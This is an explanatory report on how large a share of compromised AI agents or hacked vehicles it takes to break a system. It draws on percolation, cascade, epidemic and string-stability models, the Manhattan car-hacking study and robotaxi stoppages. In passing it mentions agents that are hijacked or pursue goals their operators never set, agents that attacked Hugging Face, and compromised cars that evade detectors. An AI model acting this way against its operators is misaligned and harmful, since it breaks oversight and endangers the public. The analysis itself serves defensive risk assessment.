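# Can a small fraction of compromised AI agents destabilise a whole system?

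## What to specify before estimating a fraction

A multi-agent system is a group of two or more AI agents in which each can affect what the others do or know. Most such agents today are programs built around a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. The program plans a step, carries it out with the software tools it has, checks the result and repeats the cycle. Agents may exchange messages or only read and write the same files. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, counts both as links between agents.

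In any large group of agents, some will be compromised, meaning that they no longer act as their operators intend. An attacker may hijack an agent, a fault may break it, or it may pursue a goal that its operator never gave it. The critical fraction is the smallest share of compromised agents at which a stated system-wide failure becomes likely. Any estimate of it must specify the system, because a share that is harmless in one system can be fatal in another.

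### Why groups need an estimate of their own

Hammond, Chan and colleagues argued in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that an agent can work as intended when tested alone and still contribute to serious harm in a group. They sorted group failures by the agents' objectives into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and listed seven risk factors behind them. Three of these bear directly on the critical fraction. The first is network effects, where a small change in how agents connect or behave can alter the whole group. The second is destabilising dynamics, where agents adapt to one another and a small push can tip the system abruptly into a different state, which physicists call a phase transition. The third is multi-agent security, where a local attack can start a cascade, a chain of failures in which each helps to cause the next. Abrupt shifts are the reason to look for a critical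 fraction, because if damage only rose in proportion to the number of compromised agents, an operator would only need to know the damage per agent.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) treats multi-agent security as a field of its own. The field studies threats that appear or grow because agents interact, directly or through a shared environment, as well as the defences against them and how much those defences reduce performance. Two of the threats the paper lists mark the ends of the range that an estimate has to cover. In a swarm attack, many weak agents together attack a target that none could overwhelm alone. In a cascade attack, a local action brings down the system, and a single agent may be enough to cause it.

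In 2025 much of this rested on analogy (power blackouts, the stock-market flash crash of 2010) and on laboratory demonstrations, because few large populations of agents existed. Such populations now exist. OpenAI set around 10,000 agents to work on one open problem in mathematics and had a proof within 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) notes that Moltbook, a social platform for agents only, has hundreds of thousands of them. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) counts three prominent recent incidents in which several agents worked together, including the attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face.

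Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that few yet connect their agents deliberately. A typical customer-service system passes a query from one agent to the next, often with only one active at a time. A fraction is not very useful for a chain of five agents, because it can only change in steps of 20%, and the operator does better to examine each agent individually. Estimating a fraction is more useful for large populations, including unplanned ones in which agents interact through shared documents, calendars or code.

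### A network of ten agents

For example, a system might have ten agents, A to J. A is linked to B, C, D, E, F and G. B and C are also linked to each other. G is linked to H, and H, I and J form a triangle.

In network terms, each agent is a node, each link is an edge, and the pattern of edges is the topology. An agent's degree is its number of edges, which is six for A, two for G and one for D. A is a hub, an agent with far more links than most others. All ten agents form one cluster, a set of agents that can reach one another along the edges. Removing D leaves the other nine in one cluster, but removing A leaves five clusters, the largest with four members. Although G has only two edges, removing it splits the network into clusters of six and three. Percolation is the sudden appearance or loss of a connected path or cluster across a whole system as nodes or edges are added or removed.

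Now suppose that no agent is removed. All the agents start with the same rule, and each switches to a new rule once at least half of its neighbours have switched. If A is compromised and always pushes the new rule, B, C, D, E, F and G all switch. H does not, because only one of its three neighbours has switched, so the new rule reaches seven of the ten agents. If D is compromised instead, no other agent switches, because D is only one of A's six neighbours. Compromising G also has no effect on the others, although removing G cut the network in two.

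One compromised agent is always 10% of this system. The "at least half" in the example is the threshold for an individual agent, not the critical fraction. The critical fraction is a threshold for the whole system, and it depends on the agents' thresholds, the topology and where the trouble starts.

### Four things to fix first

**Which agents count.** The fraction depends on the total number of agents, which in many deployments changes while the system runs. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, calls claims based on a fraction incomplete unless rules for admission and identity determine which agents belong to the population. Suppose 10 agents in 1,000 are compromised and each starts nine helpers that are also compromised. The share rises to 100 in 1,090, or about 9%, without any new break-in. If instead the other 990 agents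 each start one uncompromised helper, the share falls to about 0.5%, even though the same 10 agents are still compromised.

The number of agents is sometimes the wrong denominator. When cars stop dead on a road, the number of disabled cars per kilometre of lane matters more than their share of the traffic. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, estimated that about 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane would break up Manhattan's street network. That is 13% of the cars when each kilometre of lane holds 100, and 26% when it holds 50. Another option is to measure the share of links. In the network above, A is a tenth of the agents but has 6 of the 22 edge ends, or 27%.

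**What counts as failure.** Delay, standstill, a wrong decision and a lasting takeover are different events, and the same system can have a different critical fraction for each. A definition of failure should specify the event, a time limit and a probability. Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents that had settled on one of two words, planted some that always used the other, and recorded the smallest share of planted agents at which the population switched in half of the runs. A 50% threshold is reasonable for comparing networks, but an operator who can accept only a 1% chance of failure needs the share at which the probability reaches 1%, which will be lower.

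The definition should also include the state to which the system might move. In *Indirect tipping*, Baronchelli (2026) found that a group of language-model agents can resist a direct push towards a new convention but still adopt it through an intermediate one, sometimes with fewer adversarial agents. A fraction measured only for the direct route can therefore overstate how many compromised agents the system can withstand.

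It is also useful to measure how often the system fails with no compromised agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managing job queues, with no other means of coordinating, flooded a system of limited capacity with requests. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. No one had hijacked any of the agents, so the critical fraction for that failure in that set-up is zero.

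**What the compromised agents do.** "Malicious" is too vague to calculate with. The mathematics differs for an agent that stops responding and one that lies persuasively. It also differs for accidents and attacks, because accidents strike more or less at random, whereas an attacker may be able to choose the hubs. Yang and colleagues ask for the adversary's position, powers and persistence, and they treat control of an ordinary member separately from control of a shared component such as the coordinator, message router or common memory.

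The estimate depends on **whether compromised agents convert others**. If they do, the starting fraction is only an initial condition. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that network structure, routing rules and shared memory then determine how fast the compromise travels. Anderson distinguishes two routes. Bad behaviour can pass from one agent to another, so that the number of compromised agents grows by contact. Or many agents can pick it up from something in their shared environment, such as a code repository, and the number may then jump at once, with no chain of contacts to trace.

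### Ten compromised agents in a thousand

Take a system of 1,000 agents with 10 compromised, so 1%, and vary only what the ten do.

If the ten compromised agents just stop working and the system's agents work on separate tasks, the system loses 1% of its output and the operator may not notice. But if every piece of work needs approval from all ten, all work stops.

If the compromised agents instead keep working but argue for a different rule from the one the population has settled on, the fraction needed to change the rule depends on where they sit in the network. On the most uneven network that Passaro and colleagues tested, the median critical fraction was 3% when the committed agents were on the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they were on the least connected nodes. In a system of 1,000 agents, that would be 30, 160 or 350 agents, so ten would probably achieve nothing.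 This scaling is rough because the simulations had 10,000 agents choosing between two words, and the agents' behaviour came from only four language models.

A discussion can be much more fragile than a settled convention. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) reports, from theory and experiments, that a single very stubborn and persuasive agent can take over a group's opinion. In the paper's model, each agent repeatedly moves towards a weighted average of its neighbours' views while retaining some of its own starting view, so an agent that never moves keeps pulling the others towards its view. The paper also lists having more benign agents as one protection, so the single-agent result may not hold in a population of 1,000.

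If each of the ten converts two more agents and the recruits do nothing further, the total is 30. If the recruits also convert two each, and so on, the total runs 10, 30, 70, 150, 310, 630, and the sixth round reaches everybody. In practice, some later attempts land on agents that are already compromised, so growth slows and may stop short of the full thousand. Starting with one compromised agent instead of ten delays the end by only three rounds. The key quantity is the reproduction number, the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises. If it is one half instead of two, the total grows from ten to about 20 and stops.

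Finally, suppose one of the ten is the coordinator that assigns work to all the other agents. If they carry out its instructions unchecked, compromising this one agent, 0.1% of the total, is enough to lose the whole system, and the remaining nine hardly matter. A fraction is the wrong measure for such a component, so the operator should list every part whose compromise would be enough by itself to lose the system, protect those parts separately, and estimate a fraction for the rest.

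### Matching the failure to the calculation

Six kinds of behaviour cover most of the cases researchers have analysed. Each has its own mathematics, mostly taken from older subjects such as the study of traffic flow, epidemics and fault-tolerant computing.

| Behaviour | What the compromised agents do | Calculation that suits it | Quantity that sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Stop, and stand in the way of others | Percolation: the chance that stopped agents close every path | Stopped agents per unit of shared space, and the number of parallel paths |
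| Amplifying | Pass on each disturbance larger than they received it | Stability analysis: whether a small disturbance grows or fades along a chain | The growth or damping at each agent, multiplied along the chain |
| Overloading | Drop their work onto others, or flood them with demands | Cascade model with limited capacity | Spare capacity, compared with the extra load that each failure shifts |
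| Spreading | Turn other agents into compromised ones | Epidemic model | The reproduction number, with the threshold at one |
| Holding out | Push one option and never change | Committed-minority or opinion model | The share of committed agents, their degree, and how far others yield to them |
| Voting | Cast false votes, or tell different parties different things | Fault-tolerant agreement | The number of faulty voters, compared with the number that the voting rule can withstand |

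Many systems fit more than one row. The operator can then work out a fraction for each row that applies and treat the smallest as an upper limit, because two kinds of behaviour may reinforce each other.

Voting and spreading should be checked together. The standard theory of agreement among unreliable computers deals with Byzantine faults, in which a component may behave in any way, and it assumes a fixed and known number of them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) objects that the compromised share of a deployed system can change as infections spread. Suppose the thousand agents above use a vote that can withstand 333 faulty members, and each compromised agent converts two others, once only, in the round after its own compromise. If ten are compromised at the start, the vote can withstand about 33 times that number. It still holds in the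 fourth round, when 310 are compromised, but fails in the fifth, when the number reaches 630.

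## Agents that stop and block others: hacked cars in a city

Blocking is the easiest of the six behaviours to calculate, because the compromised agents do nothing more once they have stopped. The best-known calculation produced the Manhattan threshold of about 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane. To reach it, Vivek and colleagues, a group of physicists, simulated traffic on one road, replaced the simulation with a formula, and applied the formula to a street network.

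### One road

The simulated road had several lanes, and each car followed two standard rules. A car-following rule made it speed up towards its preferred speed on a clear road and brake as it closed on the car in front. A lane-changing rule moved it into the next lane when that lane was faster and had enough room. The researchers then stopped some of the cars, left them as obstacles and observed how this affected the rest of the traffic. They repeated this for many amounts of traffic and fractions of stopped cars.

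On some roads, traffic slowed as cars merged and weaved around the disabled cars, but it kept moving. On others it stopped completely. The outcome depended on the density of disabled cars and had little to do with the total amount of traffic. As long as the disabled cars leave a gap, some traffic gets through, and extra cars only make the queue longer. Nothing gets past if they block every lane at the same place, however many other cars are on the road. Percolation theory fits the problem because the stopped cars then form a connected barrier from one kerb to the other.

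The simulated traffic halted about 15% of the time according to Thomas's *When Cyberattacks Bring Traffic to a Halt*, a synopsis for the journal's publisher, but 85% according to the preprint. The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because the share depends on which densities the researchers chose to simulate and does not give the chance that a particular road will block. They derived a formula for that chance.

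### The blocking formula

Suppose a road of length L has n lanes, each with N disabled cars at random positions. A moving car can weave between two disabled cars in neighbouring lanes only if the gap between them, measured along the road, is at least a.

Start with one disabled car in each of two lanes. Wherever the first one stands, the second closes the road if it is within a distance a ahead or a behind, a stretch of 2a in all. The chance of that is about 2a/L, or exactly, once the ends of the road are allowed for:

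p = 1 − (1 − a/L)²

With more lanes, a barrier needs one disabled car in every lane, each within a of the car in the next lane. A set of n cars contains n − 1 such neighbouring pairs, so the chance that a given set blocks the whole road is

q = pⁿ⁻¹

There are many possible sets, because any of the N cars in the first lane can combine with any of the N in the second, and so on. That makes S = Nⁿ sets. The road stays open only if every one of them fails to block it, so the chance of a blocked road is

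P = 1 − (1 − q)^S

For example, on a 1 km road with six disabled cars per lane and a gap of 14 m, p = 1 − 0.986², or about 0.0278. With two lanes there are 36 pairs, and the chance that none of them blocks the road is 0.9722³⁶, or about 0.36, so the probability of a blockage is about 64%. With three lanes there are 216 sets of three cars, but each blocks the road with a probability of only 0.00077, so the probability of a blockage is about 15%.

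The same formula gives the following for other densities and a fourth lane, again with a road of 1 km and a gap of 14 m:

| Disabled cars per lane | Two lanes | Three lanes | Four lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% | 3% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% | 46% |

When the probability of a block is small, it grows roughly as N to the power n. Doubling the number of disabled cars makes a block about eight times as likely on a three-lane road and about sixteen times as likely on a four-lane road. Extra lanes therefore protect a road very well against a few stopped cars but much less well against many. The same pattern should hold for agents that share some other resource with parallel channels, if the channels fail independently and work can switch between them.

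The formula makes two doubtful assumptions of independence. First, it treats the 216 sets as separate chances, although many share cars, so it counts some blockages more than once. The effect is small for two lanes, but for three lanes, correcting for the overlap lowers the 15% to about 13%, and the 82% at 13 cars per lane to about two-thirds.

The second is physical and probably matters more. The formula assumes that disabled cars are scattered independently along the road, but real cars bunch together and stand side by side at red lights. If many cars are disabled at a red light at once, they are far more likely to block every lane than the same number spread evenly over a kilometre.

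### From one road to a city

For a given density of disabled cars, the formula gives the probability that each Manhattan street is blocked, based on its length and number of lanes. Vivek and colleagues randomly removed streets from the map with those probabilities and checked which parts of the network were still connected to one another.

About 2,500 disabled cars leave more than 95% of the streets connected, because drivers on a grid can get around almost any single closure. The network breaks into fragments at close to 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane. Georgia Tech's account of the work, *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), describes these fragments as small islands in which a driver might inch around a few blocks but could not cross town.

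The researchers also looked at access to hospitals, which is a more practical measure of failure than the size of the largest fragment. People in a fragment without a hospital cannot reach one by road, however large the fragment is, but a small fragment with a hospital may serve its residents well enough.

Manhattan's threshold does not apply directly to other cities. Peter Yunker, one of the study's leaders, expected cities without a large regular grid to do worse, and named Atlanta, Boston and Los Angeles. *Resilience and efficiency in transportation networks* (2017) provides some evidence against this for Los Angeles. It modelled the roads of 40 American urban areas and found that the random loss of 5% of road links increased delays by 9.5% in Los Angeles and by 56% in San Francisco. These figures measure delay rather than disconnection, and the same added delay is a smaller percentage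 increase in a city where traffic is already slow. Still, a sixfold difference between two cities in the same state is a good reason to calculate the threshold from each city's own road map.

### One threshold, several percentages

News reports and summaries of the study give the critical fraction as 10%, 20% or 30%. Most of the confusion disappears once each figure has its denominator:

| Figure | Share of what | What happens |
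|---|---|---|
| 13 per km | Disabled cars per kilometre of lane | The street network fragments |
| About 10% | The cars that the roads could hold at most | The same |
| About 30% | The cars on the road in midday traffic | The same |
| 20% | The cars on the road at rush hour | The same |
| 10% | The cars on the road at rush hour | Emergency vehicles can no longer get through quickly |
| 20% | The cars on the road in intermediate daytime traffic | The same as in the row above |

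The first four rows describe a single threshold. Dividing 13 by each percentage gives the implied traffic, which is about 130 cars per kilometre of lane on a completely full road, 65 at rush hour and 43 at midday. The last two rows describe a milder failure with a lower threshold. They do not quite fit these traffic figures, since 10% of 65 is 6.5 disabled cars per kilometre and 20% of 43 is nearly 9, so all the percentages are best treated as rounded.

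An attacker can only hack cars that are online, so they would have to compromise a larger share of those cars than the share of all cars they want to stall. If 40% of the cars on the road are connected, stalling 20% of all cars at rush hour means compromising half of the connected ones, and stalling 30% at midday means compromising three-quarters. If only 15% were connected, even compromising every one would not fragment the network. Jesse Silverberg, another of the study's leaders, said the midday figure would be hard to reach in a hack, but not inconceivable, because a few manufacturers make so many of the cars.

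An estimate for another road system needs its own value of the gap a, because a depends on the size of the vehicles and how sharply they can turn.

### Trouble below the threshold

Traffic can stop even when the disabled cars leave a way through. Vivek and colleagues call this clogging. Moving cars that converge on a narrow gap block one another, much as grains do in the neck of a funnel.

A percolation block exists as soon as the hacked cars stop, and a map of their positions is enough to find it. A clog builds up afterwards and depends on how many cars try to use the gap and how they merge, so total traffic matters for clogs. The blocking formula leaves clogs out, so it will miss some of the roads where traffic stops.

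The city calculation has a similar gap because it treats each street as either open or closed and leaves out the queue behind a closure. In real traffic, the queue backs up through the previous intersection and delays cars that were not going to use the blocked street. The calculation also leaves out panic, people who abandon their cars and walk in the road, and any attempt to stop cars where they would do most harm. The researchers therefore present their threshold as an upper bound on the number of disabled cars needed. Drivers pushing dead cars aside and tow trucks removing them would raise that number, but in a sudden mass stoppage this help would come slowly.

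In 2020, Vivek, Yanni and two others from the same circle studied queues in *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles*, which simulated moving traffic on grids of one-lane roads. Slowdowns spread from the blocked roads to neighbouring ones soon after the hack. Their severity depended on the density of hacked cars, the time since the hack and the size of the grid. After enough time, even low fractions of hacked cars caused serious gridlock.

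One-lane roads are the harshest case, because a single disabled car closes the road (in the formula, n = 1 gives q = 1). The low fractions in the follow-up therefore do not transfer to Manhattan's multi-lane avenues. How long cars stay stopped is likely to matter on other roads too. A density of stopped cars that is harmless if crews clear it in ten minutes may bring a district to a standstill if it lasts two hours.

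### Robotaxi fleets that stopped

Recent experience with mass stoppages comes from accidents. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, was running about 1,000 cars in the city then, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the answer. This worked for the first few hours, and Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that, by the company's count, its cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive faster than the staff could answer them. The company has about 70 remote assistants, according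 to The Voice of San Francisco's report on a City Hall hearing. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections until they got one. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says ordinary congestion and other drivers caused some of the stops. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is almost certainly the number of stops, because Waymo had fewer cars than that in the city.

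The filings do not give the total number of vehicles on the streets, so the share of traffic that stopped cannot be calculated. Even if all 829 cars had stopped at the same moment, they could have reached a density of 13 per kilometre on only 64 km of lane, and a third of San Francisco has far more than that. In fact they stopped at different times. Waymo has not disclosed how long the stops lasted, but if the average was ten minutes, about 24 cars would have been standing at once, averaged over the 11 hours, with more in the evening. The city was nowhere near the fragmentation that Vivek and colleagues calculated for Manhattan.

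The stopped cars still did harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the Saturday before. One stopped robotaxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of crews at two fires, including the one at the substation. Seven incidents involved blocked public-transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, one of which lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency believes its records miss many incidents because staff had more urgent work than writing them down. It also concedes that the effects of the robotaxis are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

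The critical fraction of hacked cars is far lower for delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes than for fragmenting the street network. One stopped car in the wrong place is enough to delay an ambulance, so the risk of such a delay depends mostly on how many cars are stopped, for how long, and how often an emergency vehicle needs the same street.

The San Francisco reports also support the doubt about random placement. A quarter of the 42 reports mention more than one driverless car. The cars were stopping because traffic lights were dark, so they tended to stop at intersections, where a blockage is most disruptive because it can close several streets at once. An estimate that places stopped cars at random will therefore understate the disruption from a fleet that reacts to a common trigger.

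A stoppage in the Chinese city of Wuhan had a different trigger. On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the middle of the road. Reuters (2026) quoted a traffic police officer who put the number at 100 or more. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese report published a hundred days later, between 80 and 100 cars stopped on main roads such as the second and third ring roads after they lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform. Their software halted them on the spot, which it classed as the lowest-risk action. The stoppage caused severe congestion and several rear-end collisions, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. AP reported no injuries.

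A hundred cars are very few for a large city, but these stood on fast roads, where drivers have little time to react and few places to turn off. A percolation model also cannot show the harm from collisions, because it only tests whether a route through exists. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported in August that the service had reopened in three districts of Wuhan after about four months off the city's streets.

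On 4 July 2026, crowds leaving the Independence Day fireworks in San Francisco filled the roads near the Presidio, a park by the Golden Gate Bridge, and dozens of Waymo cars were caught in the jam, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (2026). Some ran out of charge, and tow trucks had to remove them. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that the cars without charge then blocked traffic themselves. Vivek and colleagues fix the number of disabled cars at the start and then calculate the congestion. In San Francisco, congestion disabled the cars, and each car that ran out of charge in its lane could hold up others until their batteries ran low too. For a fleet that can fail this way, the number of cars stopped at the start is only a lower limit on the number that will end up blocking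 the road.

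## Agents that amplify disturbances: stop-and-go traffic

Traffic can slow to a crawl and speed up again without an accident, roadworks or a stopped car blocking the road. Traffic engineers call this a phantom jam or a stop-and-go wave. It comes from the way each driver reacts to the car ahead, so a compromised car can make it worse while moving with the rest of the traffic.

### How a small braking grows

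Suppose a line of cars is travelling at 50 km/h and the first driver briefly slows by 5 km/h. The second driver reacts a moment late, after the gap has shrunk, and has to slow by a little more, say 5.5 km/h, to open it again. The third slows by about 6 km/h, and so on. If every driver slows by 10% more than the one ahead, the 26th car stops. If every driver instead keeps enough distance to slow by 10% less than the one ahead, the 26th car slows by less than 0.5 km/h.

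A car's gain is the size of its change of speed divided by that of the car ahead. The gain is 1.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Gains multiply along the line. A line of cars is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass back through it. Because the gain depends on how fast the speed of the car ahead oscillates, strict string stability requires a gain of at most one at every frequency.

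Adaptive cruise control, which uses radar to keep a set distance from the car ahead, shows how this works in practice. Gunter, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Compromised ACC vehicles can degrade current mixed-autonomy traffic performance while remaining stealthy*, use a common model in which the car's acceleration is

a = k₁(s − τv) + k₂Δv

The gap to the car ahead is s, the car's own speed is v, and Δv is how much faster the car ahead is going. The system aims for a gap of τ seconds, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly it corrects errors. If the speed ahead oscillates with a period of T seconds, and ω = 2π/T, standard stability analysis gives a gain of

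g = √[(k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁τ + k₂)²ω²)]

This stays at or below one at every frequency exactly when k₁τ² + 2k₂τ ≥ 2.

With k₁ = 0.1, k₂ = 0.4 and an oscillation that repeats every 40 seconds, a two-second gap between cars gives a gain of 0.98, and after 50 cars the oscillation has shrunk to about a third of its original size. If the gap is cut to one and a half seconds, the gain rises to 1.03 and the oscillation is more than four times as large after 50 cars. Real systems tend to amplify disturbances. According to Gunter and colleagues, none of the commercial systems that researchers had tested was string stable.

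### Ring-road experiments

In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues showed that a traffic jam can form without an outside cause. According to Futility Closet's *Traffic Waves* (2015), they spaced 22 drivers around a 230-metre circular track, about one car every 10 metres, and asked them to hold a steady 30 km/h at a safe distance. Small irregularities appeared within a couple of laps and grew into a jam that crept backwards around the circle. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (2009), by Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, gives detailed data from a circuit experiment by the same group. Traffic flowed evenly at first and the jam appeared after roughly ten minutes, so a short test can miss this kind of instability.

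Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the experiment on a 260-metre ring and added one car whose speed a computer could control, with a human at the wheel throughout. They told the other drivers to behave as if in rush-hour traffic and to close any gap that opened, so that nobody would smooth the waves on purpose. The computer held a set speed close to the average of the traffic instead of copying the car ahead, and slowed only when safety required it. The gap in front of the car then grew and shrank, and little of the wave reached the cars behind.

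In the first run, with 21 cars, a wave appeared after 79 seconds. The researchers switched the controller on at 126 seconds and then varied its set speed:

| Phase | Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | Hard brakings per car per km | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave, no control | 3.31 | 8.58 | 1,827 |
| Set speed 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 3.45 | 1,780 |
| Set speed 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 0.21 | 1,915 |
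| Set speed 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 0.12 | 2,085 |
| Set speed 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 2.50 | 1,952 |
| Set speed 7.5 m/s again | 1.14 | 0.31 | 1,938 |
| Control off | 1.44 | 2.95 | 2,133 |

In the best case, controlling one car in 21 (4.8%) cut the spread of speeds by 81% and fuel use by 42.5%, eliminated nearly all hard braking, and raised throughput, the number of cars passing per hour, by 14%. The effect depended on the controlled car's target speed. At 8 m/s, the target was faster than the traffic, so the car caught up with the one ahead and had to brake, and the stop-and-go wave returned. The wave also returned after the controller was turned off, though throughput was still high in that last phase, probably because the wave had not yet regrown to its full size.

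Two further runs gave weaker results. A trained human driver who tried to hold the average speed cut the spread by about half, so the benefit did not require automation. A controller that set its own target from its speed over the previous 38 seconds cut the spread by 55%, but throughput fell by 2.5%.

One car can have such an effect more easily on a ring, because every disturbance eventually comes back to it. If 20 human drivers each had a gain of 1.05, a disturbance would grow by a factor of 2.65 as it passed through them, and the controlled car would only need a gain below 0.38 to make it shrink on every lap. On an open road, the wave can start growing again behind the controlled car and never reach it again.

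### A hundred cars on a motorway

In November 2022 a consortium of universities and carmakers tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fleet of 100 cars with modified cruise control. A central server sent target speeds to the cars, and a controller in each car combined these with readings from its own sensors. A set of 276 cameras recorded every vehicle along about four miles of the road.

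The waves did not disappear, and the researchers had not expected them to at such a low share of controlled cars. The controllers were also engaged for only part of the driving, 38% on 16 November and 78% the next day. In one wave on the 16th, two cars with active controllers visibly damped the oscillation. It grew again as four cars with inactive controllers passed through it, and then several cars with active controllers damped it once more.

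One car's effect is easier to measure. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, followed a single controlled Toyota in one lane during the same trial, in which they expected controlled cars to make up 1–3% of the traffic. The variance of speed was 52% lower in the 400 metres behind the car than ahead of it. Oscillations began to reappear after about 600 metres, and over 1,400 metres behind the car the benefit was gone. The standard deviation of speed, which is the square root of the variance, was 31% lower in the first 400 metres (about 3.1 m/s instead of 4.4), well short of the 81% reduction on the ring.

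*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) compares vehicles close behind an active controlled car with vehicles farther back, because nobody knows how the traffic would have behaved without the fleet. The vehicles close behind varied their speed less and used less fuel. In the slower traffic on one morning, a measure of the range of speeds and accelerations was 29% smaller within 300 metres of a controlled car than between 300 and 600 metres. The researchers call these findings preliminary. Their 9% gain in fuel economy comes from a simulation in which 4% of cars were controlled. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), brainai-pro's summary of a later post by the Berkeley team, reports savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars on the road.

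The comparison may make the controllers look more effective than they were. On the Toyota, strong braking by the car ahead could switch the controller off. If the rest of the fleet behaved the same way, active controllers would have been more common where traffic was already smooth. The trial is good evidence that one car can calm the traffic just behind it, but weak evidence about how much a few per cent of cars can do for a whole motorway.

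### Compromised cruise control

If driving one car carefully can smooth the traffic behind it, driving one badly may disrupt that traffic. Gunter and colleagues review earlier simulations in which every car in a line ran the same string-stable cruise control. Changing the settings on a small share of the cars made the whole line unstable, and traffic then flowed worse than it would have with human drivers.

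Those simulations used a single lane of identical cars. To get closer to present traffic, Gunter and colleagues simulated about three kilometres of a real American interstate with four to five lanes, ramps and a mixture of drivers. Cruise control drove 20% of the cars, and between 5% and 20% of those were compromised, which is 1–4% of all traffic. The compromised cars slowed down from time to time for no reason and otherwise drove normally. Each simulation covered 100 minutes of disturbed traffic, and the researchers varied the congestion and the strength of the disturbance.

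In light and medium congestion, only the strongest disturbance had much effect. It lowered average speed by more than 7% in medium congestion, and the effect grew with the share of compromised cars, but throughput hardly changed. In dense traffic, even the weaker disturbances reduced throughput, by up to 3% when 4% of the cars were compromised, while the effect on average speed was unclear. The researchers suggest this may be because dense traffic already has so many waves that a few more make little difference. They estimate that the lost time cost at most about $434 per kilometre of road per hour.

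These losses are mild compared with a blocked street. The results show no sharp threshold between 1% and 4%, which is expected if ordinary traffic is already unstable. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) used morning recordings from the Nashville road between May and July 2024 and found stop-and-go waves on every day it analysed. If failure means that waves grow, the critical fraction for such a road is zero, and compromised cars can only make the waves larger or more frequent.

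Wang, Shang and Stern (2024), in *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Vehicles*, cite simulations in which slight changes to a single car reduced throughput and raised energy use. They use stability analysis to work out which changes in a car's behaviour harm the traffic behind it. Earlier studies had mostly assumed constant or random disturbances. Estimates based on random faults may therefore understate the harm a deliberate attack could do.

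Compromised cars can also be difficult to detect. Gunter and colleagues trained a detector on the speeds of normal cars, and in their main simulations it caught at most 11% of the compromised ones. When they made the disturbances extreme, the detector found clusters of unusual behaviour but could not distinguish the cars that caused them from the cars stuck behind. A detector that compares each car with the one directly ahead might do better, because an amplifying car's speed varies more than that of the car it follows.

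### A critical fraction from the gains

Suppose a share p of the cars in a long line is compromised, with gain g_bad, and the rest have gain g_good, which is below one. After n cars, a disturbance has changed in size by a factor of

g_good^((1−p)n) × g_bad^(pn)

It grows if the average logarithm of the gain, (1 − p) ln g_good + p ln g_bad, is above zero. Setting that to zero gives the critical fraction:

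p* = −ln(g_good) / (ln(g_bad) − ln(g_good))

If healthy cars have a gain of 0.98 and compromised cars a gain of 1.5, p* = 0.0202 / 0.4257, or about 4.7%. At these gains, one compromised car cancels the damping of about 20 healthy ones. The healthy cars reduce a disturbance to 0.98²⁰ = 0.668 of its original size, and the compromised car multiplies that by 1.5, which brings it back to 1.00.

| Gain of healthy cars | Compromised gain 1.1 | Compromised gain 1.5 | Compromised gain 2 |
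|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 53% | 21% | 13% |
| 0.98 | 17% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| 0.995 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

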